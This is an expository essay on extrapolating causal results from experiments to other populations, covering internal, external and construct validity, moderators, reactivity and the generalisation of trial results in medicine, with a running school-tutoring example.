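# Extrapolating from experiments to target populations: external validity, analogy and their critics

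## What it means to extrapolate from an experiment

Extrapolation here means inferring a causal conclusion about one population from a causal finding about another. A toxicologist gives a compound to rats and wants to know whether it causes cancer in people. An economist sees good results from a pilot welfare-to-work scheme and wants to know whether the scheme would help recipients elsewhere. Both examples come from the philosopher Daniel Steel, whose book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with such inferences in biology and social science. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of that book, Trott finds the same difficulty in research on large language models. Reiss (2018) notes in *Against external validity* that biomedical researchers usually call the inference extrapolation, while others speak of external validity, which is a property of the inferred claim.

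Suppose a city's education department pays for after-school maths tutoring: two sessions a week, in groups of three, for ten-year-olds who have fallen behind. More families apply than the programme has places for, so the department draws lots. At the end of the school year, the children who won a place score higher on the maths test, on average, than those who didn't. The department ran the trial carefully and nobody disputes the result. A second city has to decide whether to buy the same programme. Its classes are larger, many of its children speak another language at home, several of its schools already run homework clubs, and it has trouble hiring teachers, let alone tutors.

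The children in the first city's trial are the study system, the population the experiment was run on (Steel and Reiss call it the model). The second city's children are the target, the population someone wants to draw a conclusion about. The second city's school board wants to know how its children would do with and without the programme, but the trial includes no measurements of them.

### What the trial establishes

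Statisticians describe a causal effect by giving each child two potential scores: Y₁, the score the child would get with tutoring, and Y₀, the score the child would get without it. The effect of tutoring on that child is the difference, Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody observes this difference, because each child either had the tutoring that year or did not. But a trial can estimate the average causal effect, the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ over all the children in the trial, which equals the mean of Y₁ minus the mean of Y₀.

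Randomisation, the assignment of children to tutoring by chance, makes the estimate possible. If the department had let parents sign up freely, the tutored group would have filled with children whose parents push them, and those children might have pulled ahead anyway. A lottery assigns children regardless of their parents, ability or anything else, so the tutored children's mean score is a fair estimate of what everyone in the trial would have averaged with tutoring, and the other group's mean is a fair estimate of what everyone would have averaged without it. These estimates are correct only on average across repeated lotteries, and a single draw, especially a small one, can still put the stronger pupils in one group by chance. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* takes this point from the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

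An average also doesn't show how the gains were distributed. The trial's average could be the same if every child gained a little, or if a minority gained a great deal while the rest gained nothing and a few lost ground. According to the summary of her work in *Randomised trials in context*, Cartwright therefore treats a successful trial as good evidence only that the treatment helped some of the participants. She holds that showing it would help some people in a target population requires further evidence.

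The average effect is a contrast, so it depends on what happened to the untutored children as much as on what happened to the tutored ones. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the protocol for a trial with online help-seekers, states that trial reports describe the new treatment at length and the control condition hardly at all, which makes it harder to tell where a result applies. In the first city, the children who lost the draw went home after school, whereas in the second many of them would go to a homework club. Even if tutored children reached the same scores in both cities, the programme would make less difference in the second.

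Random assignment also differs from random sampling, and the department did only the first. It drew lots among the families who applied, but it did not draw those families at random from the city, let alone from both cities. The same is true of medical trials. According to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, random sampling is virtually impossible in the clinic, because patients enter a trial as they happen to arrive and only if they meet its entry criteria. The comparison between treatments is fair, but the participants are a convenience sample, and applying the comparison to other patients requires an additional causal assumption. The department would have learned more about the first city from a random sample of its children, but that would still not have been a sample of the second city's children.

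### How the effect comes about

Tutoring is causally relevant to test scores if changing whether children get it changes their scores, by any amount and in either direction.

Suppose tutoring raises scores because tutored children spend more hours working problems with an adult there to correct them. This corrected practice is then a mediator, a variable on the path through which the cause produces its effect. The whole path, tutoring → corrected practice → scores, is the mechanism. Philosophers have much more elaborate notions of mechanism, but this simple one is enough for extrapolation. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, takes a mechanism to consist mainly of causes and the relationships between them, which may have a particular mathematical form.

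A moderator, in the classic definition by the psychologists Baron and Kenny, is a variable that affects the "direction and/or strength" of the relation between two other variables. The same treatment can therefore help at one value of the moderator and harm at another. How far behind a child is at the start could be a moderator, if tutoring does more for children who are further behind. The tutor's skill could be another. Tutoring does not produce either of these, so they don't lie on the path from tutoring to scores, but they affect how much tutoring changes scores.

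Khosrowi gives a toy example from microfinance that combines the two kinds of variable. Access to small loans raises household welfare because households invest the money in durable goods, so investment is the mediator. Older people tend to invest more of what they borrow, so age moderates the effect of loans on investment. Two regions could share exactly this mechanism and still differ in the average effect of a loan because one has an older population. The two cities may likewise share a mechanism but differ in the average effect, if the second has fewer children who are far behind.

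### Some effect, its sign and its size

The school board could want to conclude that tutoring would make some difference to its own children's scores, that it would raise their average score, or that it would raise the average by a certain amount. These conclusions require quite different support.

A small equation shows why. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, uses one of this form, which fits the tutoring case:

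score = c + b·X + g·W·X + v

Here X is 1 if a child gets tutoring and 0 otherwise, W is the moderator (how far behind the child started), c is a constant, and v stands for everything else that affects the score. The effect of tutoring on a child is the change in score from X = 0 to X = 1, which is b + g·W. The parameter g measures how strongly the moderator changes that effect. The average effect in a city is b + g times the city's average W. Real effects may be more complicated, but this equation is enough to distinguish the three conclusions.

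For tutoring to make some difference in the second city, b + g·W must be nonzero for at least one child there. The board would need reason to think that the path from tutoring to scores exists in its schools, for example that tutors turn up and teach material the city's test covers. It would not need to know any quantities, but the conclusion would be correspondingly weak. Tutoring could affect some children's scores and still have an average effect of zero, if gains and losses cancel out, or even lower the average score.

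For the average effect to be a gain, b + g times the average W has to be above zero. This conclusion requires more than the previous one and implies it, since a positive average guarantees that at least one child benefits. The board must now rule out a harmful influence that outweighs the good one. Khosrowi describes how supplementary teaching might have such an influence. In one population it strengthens the effect of schooling, because students go over what they did in class. In another, peers stigmatise the students who need it, and those students lose confidence and do worse on tests. A board worried about stigma would have to find out how children in its own schools treat classmates who stay for tutoring, because counting how many children are behind would not answer the question. It would still not need exact figures, since the average effect is positive if b and g are both positive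 and W is never negative.

Predicting the size of the gain in the second city requires that city's numerical values for b, g and the average W. Measuring how far behind its children are gives only the average W. If g differs between the cities, so that being a year behind makes tutoring more effective in one and less effective in the other, then using the first city's g to correct for the difference in W gives a wrong answer. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: the distribution of the moderators, the parameters that govern their influence, and the basic structure of the mechanism, meaning which variables affect which. A difference at any of these levels can make a forecast of size wrong. The more modest claim that a treatment is causally relevant at all still holds despite most differences at the first two levels, and Cartwright's and Steel's proposals mainly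 aim to establish claims of this kind.

The board could plan just as well around a smaller gain than the first city's, provided the forecast was correct, so predicting the size of an effect does not require the size to stay the same. The political scientists Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, define exact external validity as holding when an otherwise identical experiment has the same true effect in two settings, and sign-congruent external validity as holding when the two true effects share a sign. Exact external validity implies the sign-congruent kind, but not the reverse. They add that most theories in social science predict only a direction, so the weaker standard is often the right one for testing a theory.

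Knowing only the sign of an effect is less often sufficient for decisions about spending money. Tutoring in groups of three is expensive, and a school board that could hire more teachers with the same budget needs to know roughly how large the gain would be. If a charity paid for everything, the sign might be enough.

### Why not study the target itself?

The second city could run its own trial, and sometimes it should. Reiss remarks that researchers can almost always do something to study a target directly, but they study a stand-in because they expect to learn more that way. An experimenter can control a stand-in more fully, the experiment costs less, and it may raise fewer ethical problems. Steel's main biological example is the aflatoxins, which are poisons that certain moulds produce. Researchers established by experiment that aflatoxins cause liver cancer in rats, but it would be unethical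 to run that experiment on people.

The second city faces more ordinary obstacles to running a trial. It would take a school year and use money that could have paid for tutoring, and the board may have to fix its budget before the results come in. The schools most willing to take part might not be the ones the board is most worried about. The trial would also study this year's ten-year-olds, but the board is deciding what to offer future ones.

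Reiss argues that the choice to study a stand-in is normally itself a sign that it differs from the target in important ways, since otherwise researchers would have studied the target. This seems right for rats, which toxicologists use because they are not people. It is less convincing for cities. The second city relies on the first city's trial because the trial already exists, which is little evidence of how alike the two places are. Officials in the second city can list visible differences, but they don't yet know which ones matter.

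### The difference from Hume's problem

Extrapolating from an experiment can sound like the problem of induction, which philosophers trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Bread has nourished people until today, but what justifies believing it will nourish them tomorrow? Any answer seems to assume that the future will resemble the past, and the only support for that assumption is that it has held in the past. Hume's doubt applies to every inference from experience, so learning more about bread does not reduce it.

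Reiss allows that one can describe Hume's problem as a special case of extrapolation, in which the study system and the target are the same system at an earlier and a later time. But he contrasts it with the question of whether bread, which nourishes people, is safe for other species. Someone could set Hume's doubt aside, grant that like causes always have like effects, and still not know the answer, because other species digest food differently and so the causes may not be alike. More information helps with this question, unlike with Hume's. In Steel's words, which Trott quotes, populations of this sort "almost certainly differ" in ways that affect the causal relationship in question.

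On Reiss's account, only differences in the features that make the causal relation hold are important. A substance's toxicity depends on the digestive system, so differences in digestion are important for claims about toxicity. Whether printing money raises prices depends on factors such as a country's banking system and monetary constitution. For the tutoring programme, the homework clubs are probably important and the colour of the school buses is not. The language that children speak at home is harder to judge. It might matter a good deal if tutors explain problems in words, and hardly at all if they work through them on paper. The board could find out by looking at how the tutoring works.

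Even when the target is the same place at a later date, there can be reasons to expect a change, and the intervention may be one of them. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, about a government irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first poor and rich villagers both gained. But growing two crops required quick harvests, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire field hands. Wages for the poor declined, and so did the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that landowners had used to secure their labour. The project had changed the village so much that its earlier state was a poor guide to its later one. Similarly, if a city puts tutors into every school, its homework clubs may close for lack of children, and the tutoring would then replace help that it used to supplement.

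## Internal, external and construct validity

Social scientists would say that the first city's education department cares about the internal validity of its conclusion, and the second city's school board cares about that conclusion's external validity. The American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced these terms in 1957. Over the following decades, he and his collaborators revised the definitions several times and added two more types of validity, which many people who use the original pair now leave out.

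### From two questions to four validities

Campbell introduced internal and external validity as questions for a researcher to ask about an experiment. *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences* (Jiménez-Buedo and Russo, 2021) quotes both questions in its history of the distinction. For internal validity he asked, "did in fact the experimental stimulus make some significant difference in this specific instance?" For external validity he asked, "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized?" The answer to the first question is yes if the tutoring programme made a difference to the children in the trial, even if nobody knows which part of it was responsible.

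Campbell wanted a practical guide for people who evaluate social programmes, many of them in remedial education. Its most useful part was a list of threats to validity, which are common reasons a conclusion may be wrong. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, first published in 1963, Campbell and Stanley checked 16 designs against 12 such threats. Several of the threats to internal validity apply to tutoring. Children get better at maths as they grow older, and those a school picks for their low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, with or without a tutor. Assigning tutoring by lottery solves both problems, because they then affect tutored and untutored children alike. But it doesn't stop the weakest tutored children from dropping out before the final test, which would make the programme look better than it was.

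By 1979 Campbell and his fellow psychologist Thomas Cook were distinguishing four validities. For the tutoring trial, they correspond to these questions:

- Statistical conclusion validity: did tutoring and higher scores really go together, or could the difference be chance?
- Internal validity: did the programme cause the difference?
- Construct validity: are "tutoring" and "maths ability" the right names for what the department provided and measured?
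- External validity: does the causal relationship hold for other people, settings and times, and with other measures of the cause and the effect?

A construct is a theoretical concept, such as maths ability, that researchers can study only through something concrete, such as a score on a particular test. But the test might mostly reward speed or familiarity with a certain style of question. Construct validity is the extent to which the things researchers manipulated and measured match the constructs named in their conclusion.

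The psychologist Lee Cronbach offered a competing scheme in 1982. He described a study by its units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings, and used the initials in three ways. Lower-case utos stands for the particular ones in the study, such as its children, tutors, test and schools. Upper-case UTOS stands for the general categories that the research question is about, such as small-group tutoring for children who have fallen behind. *UTOS, with an asterisk, stands for those that the researchers did not study but to which someone would like to apply the finding, such as those in the second city. Cronbach thought the question of interest was usually about *UTOS, so he objected to Campbell and Stanley's view that internal validity matters most.

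Campbell's group eventually adopted Cronbach's scheme in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell 2002). There, statistical conclusion validity and internal validity concern only utos, construct validity concerns the step from utos to UTOS, and external validity concerns the step from utos to *UTOS. Under this scheme, a researcher already goes beyond her data when she says what she studied.

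### Is validity a property of a study, an inference or a claim?

In 2002, Shadish and his co-authors wrote that "validity is a property of inferences". This corrected Campbell and Stanley, who had written of the validity of designs, and the common habit of describing a trial itself as having high internal validity. They pointed out that a randomised design does not guarantee a valid inference, and that the same design can contribute to better or worse inferences in different circumstances. They nevertheless continued to refer to the validity of experiments "for convenience".

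Jiménez-Buedo and Russo think this convenience is harmful because it suggests that every experiment supports exactly one inference. Their example is the widespread opinion that randomised trials have high internal validity and low external validity. One official might conclude from the same tutoring trial that the programme would help next year's applicants in the same schools, and another that it would help teenagers abroad. The trial has no single degree of external validity that applies to both conclusions.

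The philosopher Francesco Guala uses the terms in yet another way. In *Experimental Localism and External Validity* (2003), he calls a result internally valid if the experimenter attributes an effect B to a factor A, and A does cause B in that experiment. The result is also externally valid if A causes B in other circumstances of interest. Validity in this sense depends on whether a claim is true, even if the inference behind it is bad. Suppose the board decides that tutoring will work in its schools because the two cities paint their school buses the same colour, and tutoring does work. The first city's result was externally valid in Guala's sense, but the board had no good reason to think so. Slough and Tyson's 2025 definitions are even further from inference, because they compare the true effects in two settings without referring to anyone's conclusions.

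These usages concern different questions more than they contradict each other. It seems clearest to treat validity as a property of conclusions. Internal validity is then the correctness of the conclusion that the treatment made a difference in the study, and external validity is the extent to which that conclusion holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. How well the evidence supports either conclusion is a separate matter.

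Guala and Campbell disagree more substantially about how much an experimenter has to get right about her own experiment. Guala requires her to identify the correct cause. Campbell required less, and in 1986 he proposed renaming internal validity "local molar validity" to make this clear. "Local" meant that the conclusion covered only that study, and "molar" meant that it credited the treatment as a whole package. In Guala's example, a psychologist thinks her treatment changed her subjects' behaviour, when in fact they picked up a cue about what she expected and went along with it (a demand effect). Guala counts this as a failure of internal validity. If the cue came with the treatment, Campbell could reply that the conclusion is internally valid because the package did make a difference, and that the psychologist has only misnamed the cause.

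### People, treatments, outcomes, contexts and time

External validity has several dimensions, and a conclusion can hold along one and fail along another. The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman (2022) distinguish people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In the second city the people differ, because many children speak another language at home. The treatment may differ, because a city that struggles to hire tutors might settle for less experienced ones or put five children in a group. The outcome differs if the board cares about a national exam that the first city didn't use. The context differs because several schools already run homework clubs.

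Researchers who worry about external validity often think first of recruiting a more representative sample. That helps with differences between people, but Guala notes that it does nothing about the environment and the treatment, which are the greater worry in many experiments. If the first city had drawn children at random from both cities but taught them all in its own schools with its own tutors, the board would still not know what the second city's tutors could do.

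Cook and Campbell's 1979 definition also included times. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that time needs separate treatment because every decision concerns the future. He uses "temporal validity" to mean external validity when the target is at a later date. Methods for carrying findings from place to place require the studied places to cover the target's conditions. If a missing condition exists somewhere today, researchers can run more studies, but no past study could have covered a condition that did not yet exist.

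Munger's main example is government censorship. Censoring the press gave a regime favourable news coverage until enough people had camera phones and internet access. No number of earlier cases could have shown how camera phones alter the effect of censorship, because nobody in those cases had one. He gives a simpler example from research on family size, in which economists use the sex of a couple's first two children to study the effects of having more. If a country began strictly enforcing a two-child limit, the sex of those children would no longer affect family size there, whatever the country's earlier data showed.

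Some results fail to hold in later years even though nothing new has happened. Munger cites work by the economists Rosenzweig and Udry, who found that several prominent studies relied on data from a single year of unusually good rain, which inflated the effects. Further studies in drier years would reveal that sort of error, but not the effect of a technology that nobody has invented yet.

Taken strictly, the argument is too strong, because every future date brings something new and so no finding would ever apply to the future. Munger admits that this version is extreme and that some knowledge must carry over. A new development matters only if it moderates the effect in question. Camera phones matter a great deal for censorship but probably very little for whether corrected practice helps a child with fractions. A free homework app, however, might reduce tutored children's advantage over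 the others.

Munger's more defensible claim is that social science works as long as researchers learn things faster than their findings go out of date, and that this no longer holds for online behaviour. A field experiment can take years to go from grant application to published article, and by then the platform it studied may have changed greatly. He recommends more descriptive research, which is easier to keep up to date, and better theory about which changes matter. Theory is unavoidable in any case, because somebody has to suspect that phones affect censorship before anyone collects data on phones.

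### Does internal validity come first?

Guala holds that internal validity comes before external validity, both in the order researchers address them and in the order they can establish them. He sees little point in asking whether a result holds outside an experiment until we are confident that it holds inside. Many methodologists agree, and the idea sounds like common sense, but it combines several claims, some much better than others.

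The claim that a result can't be externally valid unless it is internally valid is true on Guala's account, but only because he defines an externally valid result as one that holds both in the experiment and elsewhere. The second city's board wants to know whether tutoring would work in its own schools. It might still work there even if the first city had botched its trial, or if tutoring had failed in the first city because the tutors never turned up. In either case, the board would lose a reason for concluding that tutoring would work in its schools.

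Another claim, that researchers must settle what happened inside the experiment before they consider anything outside it, seems false. Suppose the first city's trial was small and its result could have been luck. If ten other cities then try tutoring and all find gains, the department has more reason to believe its own result. Researchers also draw on outside knowledge whenever they decide which alternative explanations to take seriously. The conference paper *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity* (2012) likewise argues that external validity matters for the internal validity of an experimental result.

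The chronological claim is no better. Before the experiment begins, an experimenter has to choose whom to recruit, what to give them and what to measure, and she can't choose sensibly without some idea of where she wants the results to apply.

Campbell and Stanley had a different reason for putting internal validity first. According to Creative Wisdom's *Threats to validity of Research Design*, a teaching page, they called internal validity indispensable but thought the question of external validity could never be completely answered. Both points may be right without making internal validity more important. A lottery doesn't completely answer the question of internal validity either, since a single draw can produce groups that differ by chance. Other kinds of validity are also indispensable. In *The Necessity of Construct and External Validity for Generalized Causal Claims*, Esterling, Brady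 and Schwitzgebel (2023) argue that a general causal claim requires assumptions about internal, construct and external validity together, and that internal validity has no special status among them.

In practice, if the department has good reason to think that its result is spurious, the second city still shouldn't spend money working out whether the result would hold there.

### Do the two validities trade off?

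The other common thesis is that researchers can increase one kind of validity only by reducing the other. Campbell and Stanley said that features which increase one may jeopardise the other, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has called the trade-off a "well-known methodological truism". Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, noticed that the same literature also treats internal validity as a precondition of external validity, which is hard to reconcile with a trade-off. If a result needs internal validity to have any external validity, it is unclear how an experimenter could gain external validity by giving up internal validity, or why increasing internal validity would reduce external validity when it should, if anything, help.

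The conflict is real if internal validity is all or nothing, but it largely disappears if both validities come in degrees. Let p be the probability that the conclusion is right about the study, and q the probability that it carries over to the target, given that it is right about the study. The probability that it is right about both is p × q. To take invented numbers, a tightly controlled experiment might have p = 0.95 and q = 0.4, which gives 0.38, while a looser one might have p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, which gives 0.56. The theses are therefore compatible. Some internal validity is required, since the product is zero when p is zero, but an experimenter can still gain by giving up a little of it.

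This shows only that trade-offs are possible. Whether they are typical depends on the usual argument for them, which is that experimenters get internal validity by controlling the setting, that control makes the setting artificial, and that results from artificial settings don't carry over to ordinary life.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller dispute the middle step of this argument. They find that writers rarely define artificiality except as a failure to reflect the real world, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It is also not obvious which experiments count as artificial. They compare a laboratory experiment that pays people to do simple sums with an imagined field experiment in which researchers introduce money into a remote community that has never used it. The field experiment would surely be stranger for its subjects.

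In their view, more specific versions of the complaint don't produce a trade-off either. Economists often keep the players in laboratory games anonymous, while in ordinary life people deal with friends and colleagues. Anonymity is not a defect if the experimenter wants to know how strangers behave, but if she wants to know how people behave in general, the problem is that she has tested only one level of familiarity between players. An experiment conducted only among close friends would have the same problem, even though friendship isn't artificial.

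Their main case is a field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in ten day-care centres in Haifa. Parents kept arriving late to collect their children. From the fifth week until the seventeenth, six of the centres fined parents who came ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Late arrivals went up and stayed up after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had previously been unsure what would happen if they were late, and that they learned the price from the fine.

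Jiménez-Buedo and Miller argue that Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment does not fit the standard view that field experiments are weak in internal validity and strong in external validity. A laboratory could hardly have reproduced the vague understanding between parents and managers on which the explanation depends, so moving the experiment there would have damaged its internal validity. Gneezy and Rustichini also made only modest claims about generality, because their result might depend on the size of the fine or on other particulars of the setting. Repeating the experiment elsewhere with variations would address both kinds of doubt.

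That is a good argument against a general law, but a weaker one against trade-offs within a single study, where researchers have one budget and cannot repeat everything. Shadish, Cook and Campbell made a similar point when they wrote that organisations willing to tolerate random assignment are probably less representative than those willing only to be measured. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller dismiss this as purely pragmatic, but if only the best-run schools would agree to draw lots for tutoring, a school board elsewhere would still have trouble applying the results. *The (misconceived) distinction between internal and external validity* (2015) goes further than they do, arguing that both the priority thesis and the trade-off thesis misdescribe how the two validities are related.

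Some of the confusion may be historical. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo report an argument by Nagatsu and Favereau that field experiments in economics come from two traditions. Researchers from the laboratory tradition worry that their experiments are artificial. Evaluators of social programmes already run their experiments in real schools and clinics, but worry that what worked in one place won't work in another. Both groups call their worry a concern about external validity.

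### Reactivity

People sometimes behave differently because they know that someone is studying them. Researchers call this reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect. It is common, but methodologists have disagreed about which kind of validity it threatens. Campbell and Stanley listed "reactive arrangements" among the threats to external validity. Shadish and his co-authors moved reactivity to construct validity, arguing that participants' perceptions of the experiment are part of the treatment they actually received. Guala's demand effect counts as a failure of internal validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller think that reactivity harms both internal and external validity, which is one reason they doubt that it could explain a trade-off between them.

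A little arithmetic helps. Suppose that being in a study adds h₁ points to a child's score if she has tutoring, and h₀ points if she doesn't. The difference between her two potential scores is then

(Y₁ + h₁) − (Y₀ + h₀) = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (h₁ − h₀),

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the scores she would get if nobody were studying her.

If the researchers' visits to the school make all the children try harder by the same amount, h₁ equals h₀ and the extra effort cancels out. Everyone's scores are higher than usual, but the estimated effect of tutoring is right. None of the three kinds of validity fails unless someone uses the trial to predict the scores themselves rather than the difference between the groups.

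If the tutored children feel special and work harder in all their lessons, h₁ is larger than h₀. The lottery still assigned children at random, and being in the tutored group did raise scores, so that conclusion is internally valid in Campbell's sense. But part of the gain came from feeling special, so crediting all of it to tutoring misnames the cause, which is a failure of construct validity. On Guala's stricter definition, it may also be a failure of internal validity.

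The children who lost the draw can react too. They might work harder to prove that they don't need a tutor, or give up because they feel passed over. Methodologists call these reactions compensatory rivalry and resentful demoralisation. Rivalry raises h₀ and makes tutoring look less useful, while demoralisation does the reverse. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo mention compensatory rivalry as one of several threats that Campbell's group moved from one validity to another over the years, which suggests that the group cared more about a complete list than about which validity each threat came under.

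The equation is too simple in a further case, where being watched changes the tutoring itself. Perhaps the tutors prepare properly only when they expect a researcher to visit. The children then get good tutoring, and the department is right that it works, but the effect shrinks when the researchers leave. Observation is a moderator here, and a school board that expected the same gain from unobserved tutors would be mistaken about external validity.

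Reactivity can therefore undermine different kinds of validity, depending on where the reaction enters and what somebody concludes. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. To deal with children who feel special, the department could give the other group a reading club with just as much attention. To find out whether tutors slack off, it could stop the visits in some schools. Sometimes researchers can avoid the problem by not telling people about the experiment, as in the Haifa day-care centres. Even there, a parent might have discovered that other centres charged no fine and come late in protest. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller raise this possibility but doubt it, because the lateness continued after the fine ended.

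### What the two-way distinction leaves out

A researcher who sorts every doubt about an experiment into internal or external validity will misclassify doubts about constructs. Esterling and colleagues show why with an invented example. A research group wants to raise turnout for jury service. In one Californian county, it sends half the people summoned an ordinary reminder postcard and the other half a postcard warning of fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10 per cent higher among those warned. The group publishes its finding that "enforcement messages" cause juror turnout. It then repeats the experiment in a richer neighbouring county, finds no effect, and concludes that affluence suppresses the effect of enforcement messages.

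Let A be 1 for someone who gets the warning postcard and 0 for someone who gets the reminder, and let B be 1 for someone who turns up and 0 for someone who doesn't. B(1) and B(0) are the two potential outcomes. Random assignment justifies the assumption

[B(1), B(0)] ⊥ A,

which means that the postcard a person gets is statistically independent of how she would respond to either one. Given this, and some technical assumptions (for instance, that one person's postcard doesn't affect another's turnout), the average effect is the turnout rate among people with A = 1 minus the rate among people with A = 0. The derivation is sound. But A stands for a piece of card with certain words on it, and nothing in the mathematics says which feature of the card mattered. Esterling and colleagues call the features that do the work the active ingredients, and the rest inert.

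The threat may have frightened people, or it may have informed them that jury service is compulsory, which many residents of the richer county already knew. If it informed them, "enforcement message" was the wrong name for the cause, and the explanation based on affluence tries to correct the wrong part of the conclusion. The choice of explanation also matters for policy, because a court that accepts the second could replace the threat with a polite sentence about the law.

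Esterling and colleagues think that researchers routinely make this inference. In a well-known 2008 study, Gerber and colleagues sent people postcards that would reveal their voting history to their neighbours, and concluded that social pressure is profoundly important in getting people to vote. "Social pressure" is an interpretation of the postcard that may well be correct, but randomisation didn't establish it. Angrist and Pischke, two leading advocates of such research designs, concede that such claims go beyond what internal validity provides and are speculative. Esterling and colleagues reply that researchers should state the assumptions behind the speculation, just as they do for their estimates.

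Jiménez-Buedo and Russo make a similar argument from a failure that philosophers usually treat as a problem of external validity. A World Bank nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers food and advice, and their children's health improved. A copy of the programme failed in Bangladesh, where the father or the mother-in-law is in charge of the food in many households. One can say that the result from Tamil Nadu didn't carry over, or that officials misdescribed it from the outset. On the second reading, the programme had worked by supporting whoever controls the household's food, who in Tamil Nadu happened to be the mother. An observer who knew Bangladeshi families could have drawn this better conclusion from the same trial.

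In some experiments it isn't clear which construct the researchers had in mind. Fielding and Knowles paid people for filling out a survey and then sent them past a transparent donation urn with a charity's logo on it. Those who only saw the urn gave almost nothing, while those whom the experimenter also invited aloud to donate gave more. This might be a finding about fundraising, but it might also be about the Dictator Game, a laboratory game in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. About half the players in that game give something, perhaps because the game itself amounts to asking them. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo argue that calling these inferences internal or external adds nothing, and that asking whether each one is correct is more useful.

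One reply, which Jiménez-Buedo and Russo grant, is that construct validity often isn't in dispute. They describe a health course meant to delay pupils' first sexual intercourse, which was tested in a trial in six junior high schools in Washington, D.C. Most people would agree that the course was an example of sex education and that the survey measured roughly what it was meant to. With that settled, speaking only of internal and external validity does little harm.

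A more ambitious reply is that construct validity is just external validity along the dimensions of treatments and outcomes. If "tutoring" is the wrong name for what helped, the mistake will show when another city provides a different sort of tutoring and it has no effect. The idea has some precedent, since Campbell and Stanley originally put concerns about constructs under external validity, and Cook and Campbell still mentioned alternate measures in their definition of it. But a department can be wrong about constructs even if it makes no claim about any other city. If the tutors in the first city drilled children on the format of the test, the claim that the programme improved the children's maths was false of those same children. Reiss responds more radically to the difficulties with these terms, proposing to reason about target systems with hardly any reference to external validity.

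A school board needs to think about constructs even if it only wants a programme that works. It could ignore which ingredient was active if the second city could buy exactly the same package, but the city has to hire different tutors, use its own classrooms and fit the sessions around the homework clubs. Each of these changes the treatment or its setting, and the board can't tell which changes are harmless until it has some idea of what about the tutoring helped.

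## Simple induction and argument by analogy

The second city's school board may not know which part of the tutoring helped. It could still buy the programme because the programme worked in the first city and nobody has given a good reason why it would fail in the second. This is simple induction, which means assuming that a result holds in other populations unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. Under this rule, the board doesn't have to show that the cities are alike, because it is up to anyone who opposes the purchase to show that they differ in a way that matters.

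### The default rule in medicine

In *How to generalize efficacy results of randomized trials*, Post, de Beer and Guyatt (2013) review methods for deciding whether a trial's result applies to patients unlike those who took part. One method is to check whether the trial admitted enough patients of the relevant kind. Another is to consult observational studies, which include a broader range of patients. They recommend a third method, applying the trial's relative effect to everyone unless there is a compelling reason to expect a substantially different one.

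A relative effect is a ratio of risks. Suppose 20 per cent of the untreated patients in a trial have a heart attack, but 10 per cent of the treated ones do. The relative risk is 10/20, or 0.5. If it is also 0.5 among healthier patients, of whom 4 per cent would have a heart attack without the drug, then 2 per cent will have one with it. The absolute benefit is ten percentage points in the trial and two among the healthier patients, so the rule allows some populations to gain more than others.

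Post and colleagues defend the rule on empirical grounds. They accept that it has exceptions, but hold that relative benefits seldom differ much between subgroups of patients, and they expect most of the compelling reasons to depart from it to concern rare side effects. According to Reiss, the economist Chris Starmer made a similar argument in 1999 by shifting the burden of proof to the critics. The rule is also practical, because every new patient differs from the trial's patients somehow, and a doctor who waited for proof that none of the differences mattered would never prescribe anything.

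However, the arithmetic gives no reason to expect ratios of risks to be especially stable. In the example, the drug raises the proportion of patients who avoid a heart attack from 80 to 90 per cent, a ratio of 1.125. A doctor who applied that ratio to the healthier patients would predict that 108 per cent of them will avoid one. Whether a particular ratio carries over depends on the treatment and the patients, so the rule needs empirical support.

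Fuller's *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence*, a reply published the same year, argues that this evidence comes from too narrow a range of conditions. Relative risks tend to agree among the trials that researchers pool in a meta-analysis, but those trials usually admit similar patients and follow similar protocols, so their agreement shows only that a result recurs under similar conditions. Many trials also exclude patients whom doctors see every day. Fuller cites a review of 283 trials in major medical journals, of which 81.3 per cent excluded patients with common additional illnesses, 54.1 per cent excluded patients taking common medicines and 38.5 per cent excluded older patients.

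Extrapolating from one group of patients to another can also fail. Surgery to clear a narrowed carotid artery and prevent a stroke greatly helps patients with severe narrowing. But when Rothwell and colleagues pooled the trials in 2003, they found that it did little or nothing for patients whose arteries had narrowed by 30 to 49 per cent.

Fuller also objects to the word "compelling", because it is arbitrary to demand compelling reasons against generalising if the reasons for it are not compelling. Post and colleagues consider observational studies too prone to bias to overturn a trial's result about benefits, and trials often leave out the patients in question, so it is hard to see where a compelling reason against generalising could come from.

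### Why ignorance should not help

Reiss thinks simple induction is either empty or unreliable. If any difference between two populations counts as a reason against extrapolating, the rule never applies, because there is always some difference. If only a compelling reason counts, the rule permits many bad inferences. A chemical that poisons one species may be harmless to another, yet before anyone has studied the second species, we usually have no compelling reason to expect a difference. Reiss grants that some results carry over safely. Parachutes protect people whose bones differ, because the effect is so large that differences between people hardly matter. Few social programmes have effects that large. Steel objects that the rule leaves too much open, including which populations are close enough for it to apply.

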